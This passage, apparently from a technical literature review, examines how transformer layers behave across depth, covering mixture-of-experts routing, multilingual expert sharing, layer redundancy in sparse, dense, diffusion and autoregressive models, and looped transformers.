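At layer 0, two occurrences of the same token share roughly 6.6 of their 8 experts, while different tokens share about 1.5. By layer 20, occurrences of the same token share only about 4.9. Different tokens share the most experts at layer 14, about 2.9. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that token identity dominates at the input and that context matters more in the middle. They call this a crossing pattern, although the curves never cross, because occurrences of the same token always share more experts than different tokens do.

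The late layers are harder to interpret. Different tokens again share fewer experts towards the output, but in programs that compiled to identical instructions, their similarity had returned to 0.207 by layer 38. The recovery for matching tokens at layer 34 had also disappeared by layer 38.

The rise in the middle may also come simply from some experts being used more often than others, rather than from shared context. One expert at layer 14 ran at 67% of all positions, so two unrelated positions would both use it about 45% of the time. The baseline of 0.016 assumes that all experts are used equally often. Comparing positions from unrelated programs would give a fairer baseline, but all the programs came from one prompt.

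The model is a hybrid with 30 layers of linear attention (a recurrent mechanism) and 10 of full attention. Routing similarity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of layer, so depth mattered more than the type of attention in this model.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* reports a similar change in gpt-oss-20b. At the first layer, the word "apple" used largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. In *Self-Routing* (2026), by contrast, each expert's most frequent tokens were a noisier mix in early layers, and stable groups such as punctuation and numbers appeared from the middle layers onwards. That model has an unusual router with no weights of its own. The two results are also compatible, because an expert could receive an arbitrary mix of tokens and still receive the same ones in every context.

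Routing's sensitivity to context may depend on whether a layer is in an encoder or a decoder, as well as on its depth. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) found that routing in encoder layers depended mainly on semantic associations, with some further influence from context. Routing in decoder layers was more variable and much less sensitive to context.

### Languages share experts in the middle layers

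Translations provide a stronger test, because they keep the meaning and change nearly every token. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages through Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE. They averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence's tokens and compared the resulting distributions $P$ and $Q$ for a sentence and its English version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

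$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

They also corrected for routing probabilities becoming more concentrated with depth. Divergence from English was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. In Phi-3.5-MoE, it appeared only after the first two layers, because the first layer sent all languages to the same few experts.

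Token-bound routing would produce high divergence at the start, since translations share few tokens. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared mathematical and medical texts with general English, divergence was highest in the middle layers, though the pattern was weaker. Together with the fall in divergence between languages in those layers, this suggests that routing there depends less on a text's language and more on its content.

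Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) largely confirmed the language result in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*. They compared the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B ran most often for each language, rather than the router's probabilities. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between these experts and those for English.

| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
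|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In the late layers, routing for every other language differs greatly from routing for English. But for Russian and Japanese, the early layers share about as many experts with English as the middle layers do, so the evidence for a distinct early stage depends on the language.

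Chen and colleagues tested what the language-specific experts do. In the same Qwen3 model, they identified experts that ran mostly for one language, blocked them in one part of the network at a time, and gave the model mathematics problems in that language. The table shows averages over eight languages.

| Experts blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the intended language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
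| Early layers | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle layers | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Late layers | 78.4% | 56.9% |

When a language's experts were blocked in the early layers, the model often misread the problem, and its accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking them in the late layers mainly affected the language of the answer. In French, the share of answers in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose slightly. Blocking experts that belonged to other languages had little effect. This is good causal evidence that early experts help the model read a language and late ones help it write in that language.

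The middle layers contain the fewest language-specific experts, so Chen and colleagues blocked fewer of them there. This makes the small effect weaker evidence that those layers are independent of language. Blocking equal numbers at each depth would make the comparison fairer.

Bandarkar and colleagues instead made the router favour experts that the model used for mathematics in English. Doing this in the middle layers raised average accuracy on mathematics in other languages by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in three models. Moving the intervention slightly outside that range of layers reduced performance. The gains are small, and the researchers tuned the settings for each model, but the effect's dependence on depth agrees with the routing records.

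### Concentrated routing and sharp predictions

Routing can also concentrate on fewer experts in later layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the entropy of the router's probabilities fell with depth in all four models, most strongly for languages other than English. They suggest that only a small group of late experts specialises in producing those languages.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports the reverse in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. The average probability of the top expert fell from 0.29 in the first layer to 0.09 in layer 7, where entropy was 4.92 nats. This entropy is equivalent to an even choice among about 137 experts, so routing in that layer was spread over many experts but far from uniform.

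Concentration is thus a poor marker of a stage. It also differs from late sharpening, which concerns the distribution over output tokens. A router could give one expert a probability near 1 while the model's output distribution remained spread over many tokens.

### When routing settles during training

Most routing choices form early in training. *OLMoE* (2024) measured router saturation, the share of a token's experts at a given checkpoint that the final model also chooses. With 8 of 64 experts chosen per token, random routing would score 12.5%. According to *Ban&Pick* (2025), about 60% of OLMoE's choices had settled after 1% of training. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), over 70% of choices in most layers matched the final routing by the midpoint of training.

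*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead compared consecutive checkpoints of small models with 64 experts. At 10% of training, 60% of tokens had the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end more than 95% did. Small changes between checkpoints can add up, so this measure can make routing look more settled than saturation does.

Later layers settled earlier during training in OLMoE, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. FLAME-MoE's deeper layers also generally settled faster. Layers therefore do not settle in the order in which a token passes through them, and a model need not learn the early stages of processing first.

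OpenMoE's routing hardly changed when its developers reduced the share of code in the training data and switched from UL2, a mixture of tasks that includes restoring removed text, to next-token prediction. The switch came after the router had settled, so this does not show that the two objectives produce the same routing. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that the neurons inside an expert may still be changing, so stable routing does not mean that the experts have finished learning.

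### Late layers in sparse and dense models

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse models make better use of their layers. The "curse of depth" is the tendency of later layers to contribute little. Among the dense models they tested, all 12 layers of the shallowest counted as useful, but only 18 of the 32 layers of the deepest did.

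They then trained two pairs of sparse and dense models from scratch, each with 16 layers and trained on 5 billion tokens. They matched each pair by active parameters, the number a model uses for one token, and scored the layers in three ways. For the usefulness score, they replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best imitates it. The score is the share of layers whose replacement raises the model's loss by more than 10%.

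The causal score measures how much the updates from later layers change when a layer is skipped, so a higher score means that layers influence one another more. The permutation score measures the relative change in loss when two layers are swapped, so a higher score means that the layers are less interchangeable.

| Model | Perplexity | Causal | Permutation | Usefulness | Useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
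| Dense, 400 million parameters | 17.56 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 14 of 16 |
| Sparse, 2 billion (400 million active) | 15.89 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 15 of 16 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 14.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 13 of 16 |
| Sparse, 7 billion (1 billion active) | 13.82 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 15 of 16 |

The sparse models do better on all three scores, which would fit the weaker effect of scale that Siji and colleagues saw in the sparse protein model ProGen3. But the rise in usefulness amounts to only one layer in the smaller pair of models and two in the larger. Perplexity improved by 1.67 and 0.70, not by the "over 2" given in the paper's text.

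The result also depends on the 10% threshold. Muhtar and colleagues tested other thresholds on a dense model with the same design and training length as the one-billion-parameter model in the table. With a threshold of 5%, all 16 of its layers counted as useful, so a sparse model could not have scored higher. They report that few layers lie near the threshold, but at this depth lowering it to 5% counts three more layers as useful, which is more than the difference between sparse and dense.

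Routing itself may raise two of the scores, so higher values may partly measure switching between experts. Even if every expert were a linear map, the layer would still be non-linear, because different tokens would go through different maps, and no single linear map could imitate it. Skipping one layer can also make later routers choose different experts, which abruptly changes those layers' updates and can raise the causal score.

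The sparse models also have five to seven times as many total parameters and predict text better. Better prediction could go with greater use of depth. In the same paper, moderate weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, improved both perplexity and usefulness in dense models. In the smaller pair, the dense model's vectors are also twice as wide. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the gain to slower growth of the residual stream's variance, but these comparisons do not separate that cause from the other possible causes.

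In another experiment, they doubled the depth to 32 layers while keeping the models at 1.2 billion parameters. The plain dense model scored 0.53 for usefulness. A model with longer training sequences, stronger weight decay, shared attention components and mixture-of-experts layers scored 0.75. This supports the combination of changes but does not show how much the mixture-of-experts layers contributed.

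The overall scores don't show where the additional useful layers are. They could be late layers, but additional useful layers early or in the middle of the model would raise the scores equally.

### Measurements still missing

None of these studies runs the full set of stage measurements on a sparse model. The routing studies do not examine how models combine the pieces of split words, measure intrinsic dimension at each layer, or track how the entropy of predictions changes towards the output. Herbst and colleagues compared sparse and dense models using probes on small numbers of neurons, and found that single neurons in experts were easier to interpret. But they kept only the best layer for each concept, so their result offers little evidence about the order of processing.

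The model pairs that Muhtar and colleagues trained would suit such tests because both models in a pair have the same depth and training text. Layer removal would need an additional control, since removing a layer from a sparse model may cause later routers to send tokens to the wrong experts. The damage would then come from both the missing computation and the changed routing. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the removal while forcing every later router to make the choices it made in the intact model.

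## Same network, different training objective

Skean and colleagues attribute both the entropy valley and the high quality of mid-layer embeddings to next-token training. They compared finished models, contrasting the autoregressive Pythia and AIM with BERT and four vision models trained with other objectives. A better test would train the same network twice on the same data, with a different objective each time. A few research groups have done this, but none measured exactly what Skean and colleagues did.

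### Why surveys leave the cause open

Existing models with different training objectives usually also differ in training data and size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the objective. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far token embeddings moved during training. In the decoder-only families Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed within a smaller region than those of rare tokens (a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average position). In the encoder EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 in the smaller model and 0.1 in the larger one. The masked objective could explain the difference, but so could EuroBERT's training data, which its developers balanced across languages.

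Other surveys weaken the contrast between encoders and decoders. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used linear probes to predict 58 psychological properties of words from every layer of ten encoders and decoders. The last layer rarely gave the best predictions. Across the models, properties of the word itself were most readable in earlier layers, and properties related to experience and emotion in later ones. Which layer seemed best for a property depended strongly on how the researchers extracted the vectors, but encoders as well as decoders had good layers before the output.

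Even comparing matched models cannot fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because most controlled comparisons also change the direction of attention. Next-token training requires attention to earlier tokens only, since a model that could attend to later tokens could read the next token from its input instead of predicting it. Masked training usually allows attention in both directions. A model that predicts masked tokens from earlier context alone would help separate the two effects.

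### Three objectives on the same sentences

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) is an early controlled comparison of six-layer transformers, with 512-dimensional vectors, trained to translate, predict the next token or restore masked tokens. All three models had the same architecture, training sentences and initial weights. The main results come from 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs, though the next-token and masked models saw only the English sentences. The findings also held for English–French data, other amounts of data and other random initializations.

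To measure what each layer kept, Voita and colleagues collected the vectors of five million occurrences of frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then calculated the mutual information between the token $T$ and its cluster $C$:

$$I(T; C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c) \log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

If a text contained only "is" and "are" in equal numbers, and each word had its own clusters, the result would be 1 bit. If every cluster instead contained the two words equally often, the result would be 0 bits, because knowing the cluster would not help identify the word.

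| Property | Translation | Next token | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the input token | Declines slightly | Declines sharply | Declines, then recovers in the last two layers |
| Position in the sentence | Still noticeable in the last layer | Fades | Fades |
| Size of the change from layer to layer | Shrinks steadily with depth | Rises and falls | Rises and falls |

The masked model's recovery is possible because a single token's vector can regain information from the other tokens in the sentence, although a network cannot regain information that a whole layer has lost. Voita and colleagues describe two phases in this model, one that encodes context and one that reconstructs the token. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 shows a similar return towards its input.

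To separate the input from the output, the study also examined positions where masked training had replaced the original token with a random one. Information about the random token fell with depth, while information about the original rose. In the next-token model, information about the current token likewise fell and information about the next token rose. Both objectives therefore make the network discard detail about its input, so this compression does not require next-token training. The objectives differ more in what replaces that detail.

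The same exchange appears in grammar. Voita and colleagues measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours had the same supertag, a label for how a word combines with the words to its left and right. In the next-token model, the left-hand part of the label became important first, then faded as information about the right-hand part formed. In the masked model, the whole label mattered less in the higher layers, so grammatical information was clearest before the output even though the model was not autoregressive. This is evidence against a purely autoregressive explanation of mid-layer quality, but it concerns single words in a shallow network, not embeddings of whole texts.

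A side effect of training can easily be mistaken for an effect of the objective. Rare tokens had an extreme influence on the rest of the sentence at every layer of the next-token model and at the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When Voita and colleagues retrained the next-token and translation models with a tenth of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. The difference therefore came from the corrupted input, which is part of masked training, rather than from the choice of token to predict.

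The amount of training also differed, since the masked model trained for a million steps and the others trained until they stopped improving. But differences between objectives were much larger than differences between random starts, so chance does not explain the overall result.

### The work left to the last layers

The translation model suggests another explanation for why middle layers do well. Its encoder passes vectors to a separate decoder, which writes the translation, so the encoder's last layers do not have to produce a word. Voita and colleagues saw an encoding phase in this model but no prediction phase. They connect this with earlier research on recurrent networks, in which translation encoders labelled phrases steadily better from layer to layer up to the top, while next-token models got better and then worse.

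If this explanation is right, changing the decoder should move the best layer even when the objective stays the same. *BAT* (2026) describes an audio model that learns by restoring masked sound, in which a six-layer transformer replaced a lightweight convolutional decoder. Mean average precision in sound classification rose from 35.4 to 37.5 out of 100. In the finished model, the best layers for probing were blocks 10–12, at the end of the encoder, and accuracy at the last block was nearly 30. The baseline models reached only about 25 at their best blocks.

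The researchers infer that a weak decoder makes the encoder's late layers keep low-level detail for the reconstruction. The result supports this inference, although the finished model may differ from the baselines in more than its decoder. It is also consistent with the results from image models in which a decoder or an added attention block took over some of the last layers' work.

Middle layers can be the most useful after other kinds of training too. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites studies of networks trained to add colour to images, whose middle layers were more useful for classification than their last ones. Colouring an image requires a detailed output but no prediction of the next element. Next-token prediction may therefore be one of several training tasks that cause the last layers to be used for producing detail. This leaves open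 whether next-token training also produces the entropy valley.

### A matched pair with 160 million parameters

In the closest modern test, *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) trained two models with the Pythia-160M architecture on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, one to predict the next token and the other as a diffusion language model. Both runs used the same data order and optimiser settings.

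Conzelmann and colleagues list four changes in their appendix, although they describe the objective as the only difference. The diffusion model has attention in both directions, receives partly masked text, and uses an otherwise unused vocabulary entry as its mask. It also counts errors only at masked positions, with weights that depend on the degree of masking. All of these are normal parts of diffusion training, so the experiment can show the effect of the whole training method but not of the prediction task alone.

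They compared layers $i$ and $j$ by the average cosine similarity between a token's vectors at the two depths:

$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}\right]$$

A value near 1 means the layers in between hardly change the vector's direction. The table gives the averages for the first four and last four layers. Conzelmann and colleagues averaged 16 values for each group, but four layers form only six different pairs. The 16 values must therefore include every pair twice and each layer's similarity with itself, which is always 1. The corrected columns leave out these self-comparisons.

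| Model | First four layers | First four, corrected | Last four layers | Last four, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.877 | 0.836 | 0.787 | 0.716 |
| Autoregressive | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.829 | 0.772 |

The diffusion model's early layers resemble one another more than its late layers do, while the autoregressive model's late layers are slightly more alike than its early ones. The correction makes both differences a third larger without changing their direction. They are still modest, and the table gives one value per model with no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of them could be due to chance.

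A pruning experiment gives the pattern some support. Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero. Conzelmann and colleagues kept the average share fixed but varied each layer's share linearly with depth, by up to eight percentage points above or below that average. At an average of 50%, they could remove 58% of the weights in the first layer and 42% in the last, or the reverse. The diffusion model consistently did better when the early layers lost more weights. The autoregressive model did better when the late layers lost more, although the choice made little difference at averages up to 40%.

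The result is consistent with Siji and colleagues' findings on masked and diffusion protein models, where skipping some of the early layers had little effect. The 160-million-parameter pair is better evidence that the training method can move redundancy from late to early layers, because the two models share the same data and architecture.

### A single dominant channel at eight billion parameters

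Conzelmann and colleagues found a much stronger version of the pattern in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch. They compared it with Llama-3.1-8B, an autoregressive model with a nearly identical architecture. In LLaDA, the early layers' vectors were almost identical across ranges of more than 15 layers. In Llama, the early layers' vectors were distinct and the later layers' vectors were more alike.

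Much of LLaDA's similarity comes from a single channel (one component of the vector). This channel, number 3848, has a very large value at every token position through roughly the first half of the network, up to five times as large as the next-largest outlier. In Llama, the largest channel changes at almost every layer. The massive activations that cause the entropy valley in autoregressive models occur at only a few tokens, unlike LLaDA's channel.

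A large constant channel can make two layers look alike even if everything else changes. Suppose this channel has the value $M$ at both layers, and the remaining components have length $R$ at each but point in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity is then

$$\frac{M^2}{M^2 + R^2}$$

If $M^2$ is 19 times $R^2$, the similarity is 0.95. When Conzelmann and colleagues set the channel to zero before comparing the layers, LLaDA's similarities fell but remained higher than Llama's, so the channel explains only part of the redundancy.

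LLaDA also depends on this channel to function. Removing it reduced accuracy on a small set of school math problems from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated a single word regardless of the question. Removing Llama's largest channel reduced its accuracy by only four percentage points. High similarity between layers therefore does not mean that everything they carry can be removed without harm.

The 160-million-parameter diffusion model has no such channel. Its early layers are still more alike than those of its autoregressive twin, so early redundancy does not require the channel. Conzelmann and colleagues expected the channel to be absent because earlier work found that large outlier channels emerge only above about 6.7 billion parameters. That explanation is plausible but untested for diffusion models. LLaDA and Llama also learned from different data, so comparing them cannot show on its own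 that diffusion training produced the channel.

Weight spectra offer a weaker link between the large and small models. For each weight matrix $W$, Conzelmann and colleagues estimated how quickly the largest eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ fall off. A slow fall-off, with a few very large eigenvalues, often indicates strong training in a few directions. They found this pattern in the early layers of both diffusion models, but not in those of the two autoregressive models. They therefore attribute the early redundancy to overtraining, whereas redundancy in late layers is often attributed to undertraining. This interpretation depends on a theory about what the spectrum measures, and they did not test it by changing how long the early layers trained.

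The larger pair, LLaDA and Llama, responded to pruning as the smaller pair did. When half of all weights were removed, pruning the early layers more heavily than the late ones raised LLaDA's accuracy by 8.4% compared with the reverse schedule and lowered Llama's by the same amount. When 70% were removed, however, LLaDA did better on question answering with heavier pruning of the late layers.

### Skipping layers in LLaDA, Dream and Qwen

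*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) added a third kind of model, a diffusion model initialized from an autoregressive one. Dream-7B started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5-7B. If diffusion training alone determined the depth profile, Dream should resemble LLaDA.

Dream resembles Qwen more than it resembles LLaDA. In LLaDA, neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 through about layer 13, and the largest changes came in layers 24–31. Dream and Qwen had no early plateau, and their similarity curves were close to each other. Conzelmann and colleagues found the same resemblance when they compared all pairs of layers.

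Goel and colleagues then skipped the layers that changed their input's direction least, never skipping two adjacent layers. They tested the models on two mathematics benchmarks and two Python programming benchmarks. The table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Layers | 2 skipped | 4 skipped | 6 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 32 | 102% | 93% | 92% |
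| Dream-7B-base | 28 | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 28 | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 85% | 43% | 5% |

Skipping six layers cuts LLaDA's computation by 18.75%. Its average score stays above 90% of the original, although its score on one programming test falls to 83% of the original. Qwen hardly works at all with six layers skipped.

Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly restructured Dream, because its base version keeps more of its score than Qwen does with four or six layers missing. But that Qwen model had received instruction training. Dream's instruction-trained version, which is the closer match, kept less of its score than Qwen with four layers missing. The table therefore does not clearly show that diffusion training made Dream more robust.

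The choice of layers does not explain LLaDA's advantage. Even with six randomly chosen layers removed, LLaDA kept 77% of its score on one mathematics test, while Qwen kept 6% when Goel and colleagues chose the layers by similarity. The way the models generate text may contribute. Qwen has to produce tokens in order, but a diffusion model can first fill in the tokens it gives the highest probability and leave the others for later passes, which could make its answers less sensitive to damage at any one step.

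LLaDA's early layers are also less redundant than their similarity suggests. Without eight non-adjacent layers, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on that mathematics test and 60% on a programming test. When the eight layers could be adjacent, it kept only 40% and 8%. Each layer makes a small change, but the changes from several consecutive layers can add up to one that later layers depend on.

### Compression in a diffusion model

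Goel and colleagues compared the vectors of consecutive tokens within a layer. In roughly the first half of LLaDA, the similarities were above 0.9, which is directly relevant to the entropy valley. In Dream and Qwen, the vectors changed substantially from token to token at every depth.

Such similarity would imply low prompt entropy. If 100 vectors of equal length had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue would account for 90.1% of the total, and the entropy would equal that of about 2.2 equally important directions, out of a possible 100.

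Goel and colleagues compared only neighbouring tokens, so LLaDA's entropy may be higher than their results suggest. But a dominant channel present at every position would make distant tokens similar too. LLaDA therefore probably compresses strongly in its first half, even though it was not trained to predict the next token. If so, the training objective would affect where and how compression arises, but compression would not be unique to autoregressive models. Calculating LLaDA's prompt entropy would settle this quickly.

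### Training that starts from another objective

Dream started from an autoregressive model's weights, which may explain why its depth profile resembles Qwen's. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that diffusion training has no effect on depth profiles. LLaDA and Qwen differ in training data and depth as well as training objective, so the difference between their profiles may not be due entirely to diffusion. Dream processes masked text with attention in both directions, as LLaDA does, so these conditions are not enough to produce an early plateau when the weights come from an autoregressive model.

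Further training can move some computations to different layers while layer similarity stays nearly the same. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the circuits in Qwen2.5 with those in Dream, and the circuits in Llama 2 with those in DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model built from Llama 2. A circuit is a small set of connections responsible for a particular behaviour. In some tasks, the circuit's average depth moved towards earlier layers after diffusion training. This shift was smaller for a task that involves comparing numbers and absent for one that involves working out which person receives an object.

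The first training objective also affects performance after a model switches to another. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained matched encoders and decoders, called Ettin, and then continued training each on the other's objective for 50 billion tokens. The converted models did not match those trained on that objective from the start. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters outperformed a converted decoder with a billion. The conversion was short compared with the original training, which used up to two trillion tokens, so these results don't show that the effect is permanent.

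LLM2Vec, the version of Llama 3 with attention in both directions, is another conversion of this kind. Its developers first trained it to restore masked tokens, predicting each one from the vector at the previous position, as a next-token model does. They then used contrastive training, with two versions of the same text as each matching pair. One version of LLM2Vec stops there, and another adds training on labelled examples.

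Skean and colleagues compared both versions with the original Llama 3. The version without labelled examples had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3, as one would expect if next-token training and one-way attention caused compression. The version with labelled examples also attends in both directions, but its prompt entropy was lower than Llama 3's. Both versions were better than Llama 3 at giving slightly altered texts similar representations.

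The direction of attention alone therefore does not determine entropy, since training on labelled examples can outweigh the effects of the earlier conversion. The conversion also changed the attention, the masked objective and the contrastive objective together, so the rise in entropy in the first version has at least three possible causes. Both versions began as Llama 3, so part of their entropy profile may be inherited, as in Dream. Measuring entropy after each step of the conversion would be more informative than comparing the finished models.

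### Matched suites and the missing measurements

Weller and colleagues trained both models in each Ettin pair from scratch, which avoids the problem of starting weights. The pairs come in six sizes, from 17 million parameters and 7 layers to one billion parameters and 28 layers. The models in a pair have the same training text, number of layers and width, and differ only in their objective and direction of attention. They also released more than 200 checkpoints per model, so others can follow how each depth profile develops.

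The Ettin paper compares finished models. Encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while decoders did better at generating text. A case study also examined gender bias. These results don't show which layer of an Ettin encoder gives the best embeddings, or whether the matching decoder has an entropy valley that the encoder lacks.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained 38 models for a similar comparison. At 210 million parameters, masked models averaged 84.9–85.1% on three sentence-classification tests, depending on how many tokens were hidden, while next-token models averaged 82.8%. The gap was widest on MNLI and almost absent on a sentiment test. The objective's effect on the quality of the finished representations therefore depends on the task, so a study of layers would also need several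 tasks.

Researchers comparing autoregressive and masked diffusion training would also have to decide what to hold equal. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple stories, with the same batch size and number of steps. The autoregressive model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000. Equal training can therefore leave two models at different points in learning. Pythia's entropy valley deepens during training, so a shallower valley in a masked model might mean only that it learns more slowly. Comparing several checkpoints of each model would guard against this mistake.

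| Comparison | Same training text | Both trained from scratch | Measurements by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, next-token and masked models | Yes | Yes | Token identity, position, grammar |
| 160-million-parameter pair | Yes | Yes | Similarity between layers, weight spectra |
| LLaDA and Llama 3.1 | No | Yes | Similarity between layers, weight spectra |
| Dream and Qwen2.5 | No | No | Similarity between layers and tokens |
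| LLM2Vec and Llama 3 | No | No | Prompt entropy, sensitivity to altered text |
| Ettin pairs | Yes | Yes | None reported in the comparisons above |

The 160-million-parameter pair comes closest to the test required for the autoregressive explanation, but similarity between layers cannot replace prompt entropy. Similarity compares one token's vectors at two depths, while prompt entropy compares different tokens at one depth. If every token's vector is the same at both depths, the similarity is 1 whether the tokens all share one direction or point in entirely different ones. Prompt entropy would be zero in the first case and at its maximum in the second.

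Similarity is also weak evidence of embedding quality, because a layer that barely changes the direction of its input could be preserving either a good embedding or a bad one. Conzelmann and colleagues tested their small models on question answering after compression, but did not test embeddings from each layer. The matched pair shows that changing the training method can change where a network is redundant. No one has measured whether it also removes the entropy valley or moves the best embeddings to the last layer.

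## Looped transformers: the same layers used repeatedly

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and its own position in the stack, so a stage at a given depth could depend on either. Looped transformers separate the two by running the same layers several times in one forward pass. Stages that depend on position should occur once over the whole pass, with late sharpening only in the last loop, while stages that depend on the weights should repeat in every loop. A mix of the two is also possible, since a layer with fixed weights can behave differently when it receives different vectors.

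### Loops and virtual layers

Each execution of a layer counts as one virtual layer. A model that runs 2 layers 8 times has 16 virtual layers but stores the weights of only 2. Many looped models also have layers that run once before the loop (the prelude) and layers that run once after it (the coda).

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues focused on four models. To count each model's virtual layers, multiply the number of looped layers by the number of loops, then add the opening and closing layers.

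| Model | Opening layers | Looped layers | Closing layers | Usual loops in training | Virtual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | 0 | 24 | 0 | 4 | 96 |
| Huginn-0125, 3.5 billion | 2 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 132 |
| Retrofitted Llama, 1 billion | 4 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 200 |
| Parcae, 770 million | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 60 |

Ouro, Huginn and Parcae were trained with a loop from the start. Retrofitted Llama was made by adding a loop to Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model that had already been trained.

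All of these models except Ouro use input injection, which feeds the opening layers' output $e$ back in at the start of every loop. In Huginn and retrofitted Llama, it takes the form

$$h_{t+1} = S(W[h_t; e])$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops, $[h_t; e]$ is the two vectors joined end to end, $W$ is a learned matrix that restores the normal width, and $S$ is one run through the looped layers. The initial state $h_0$ is random. In Ouro, each loop receives only the output of the loop before it.

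### The same attention profile in every loop

To compare looped and ordinary models, Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the mixing score is

$$\text{mixing score} = \mathrm{mean}_{i \ge 2}\left[\frac{H_i}{\log i}\right], \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of position $i$'s attention, and $\log i$ is its maximum. The average leaves out the first position, which can attend only to itself. For the fourth token, attention spread evenly over all four positions scores 1, an even split between two positions scores 0.5, and attention to a single position scores 0. A low score can mean that a layer attends to the previous token, or that it attends mostly to the first token (an attention sink).

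On 256 school mathematics problems, each looped layer's score soon became nearly constant, so the same profile recurred in every loop. The researchers then correlated the looped models' profiles with those of ordinary models, using only the opening layers, one loop and the closing layers of each looped model.

| Looped model | Ordinary model used for comparison | Average correlation | Looped layers in the profile |
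|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | 6 of 14 |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | Parcae trained with a single loop | 0.81 | 6 of 18 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | 24 of 24 |
| Huginn-0125 | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 | 4 of 8 |

The two highest correlations partly reflect layers that run only once. In retrofitted Llama, the opening and closing layers keep the first and last stages, and the loop repeats only the middle stages. Ouro is a stricter test because its whole stack loops, and its correlation is moderate (0.64 in the first loop). The paper's main text describes Ouro as closely mirroring the Llama family, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Ouro and Llama also come from different developers, so some of the mismatch may be unrelated to looping.

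### Whether training forces the repetition

Ouro's training could explain why each of its loops resembles a complete model. Its loss includes the predictions made after every loop, so each loop has to end with a hidden state the output layer can use.

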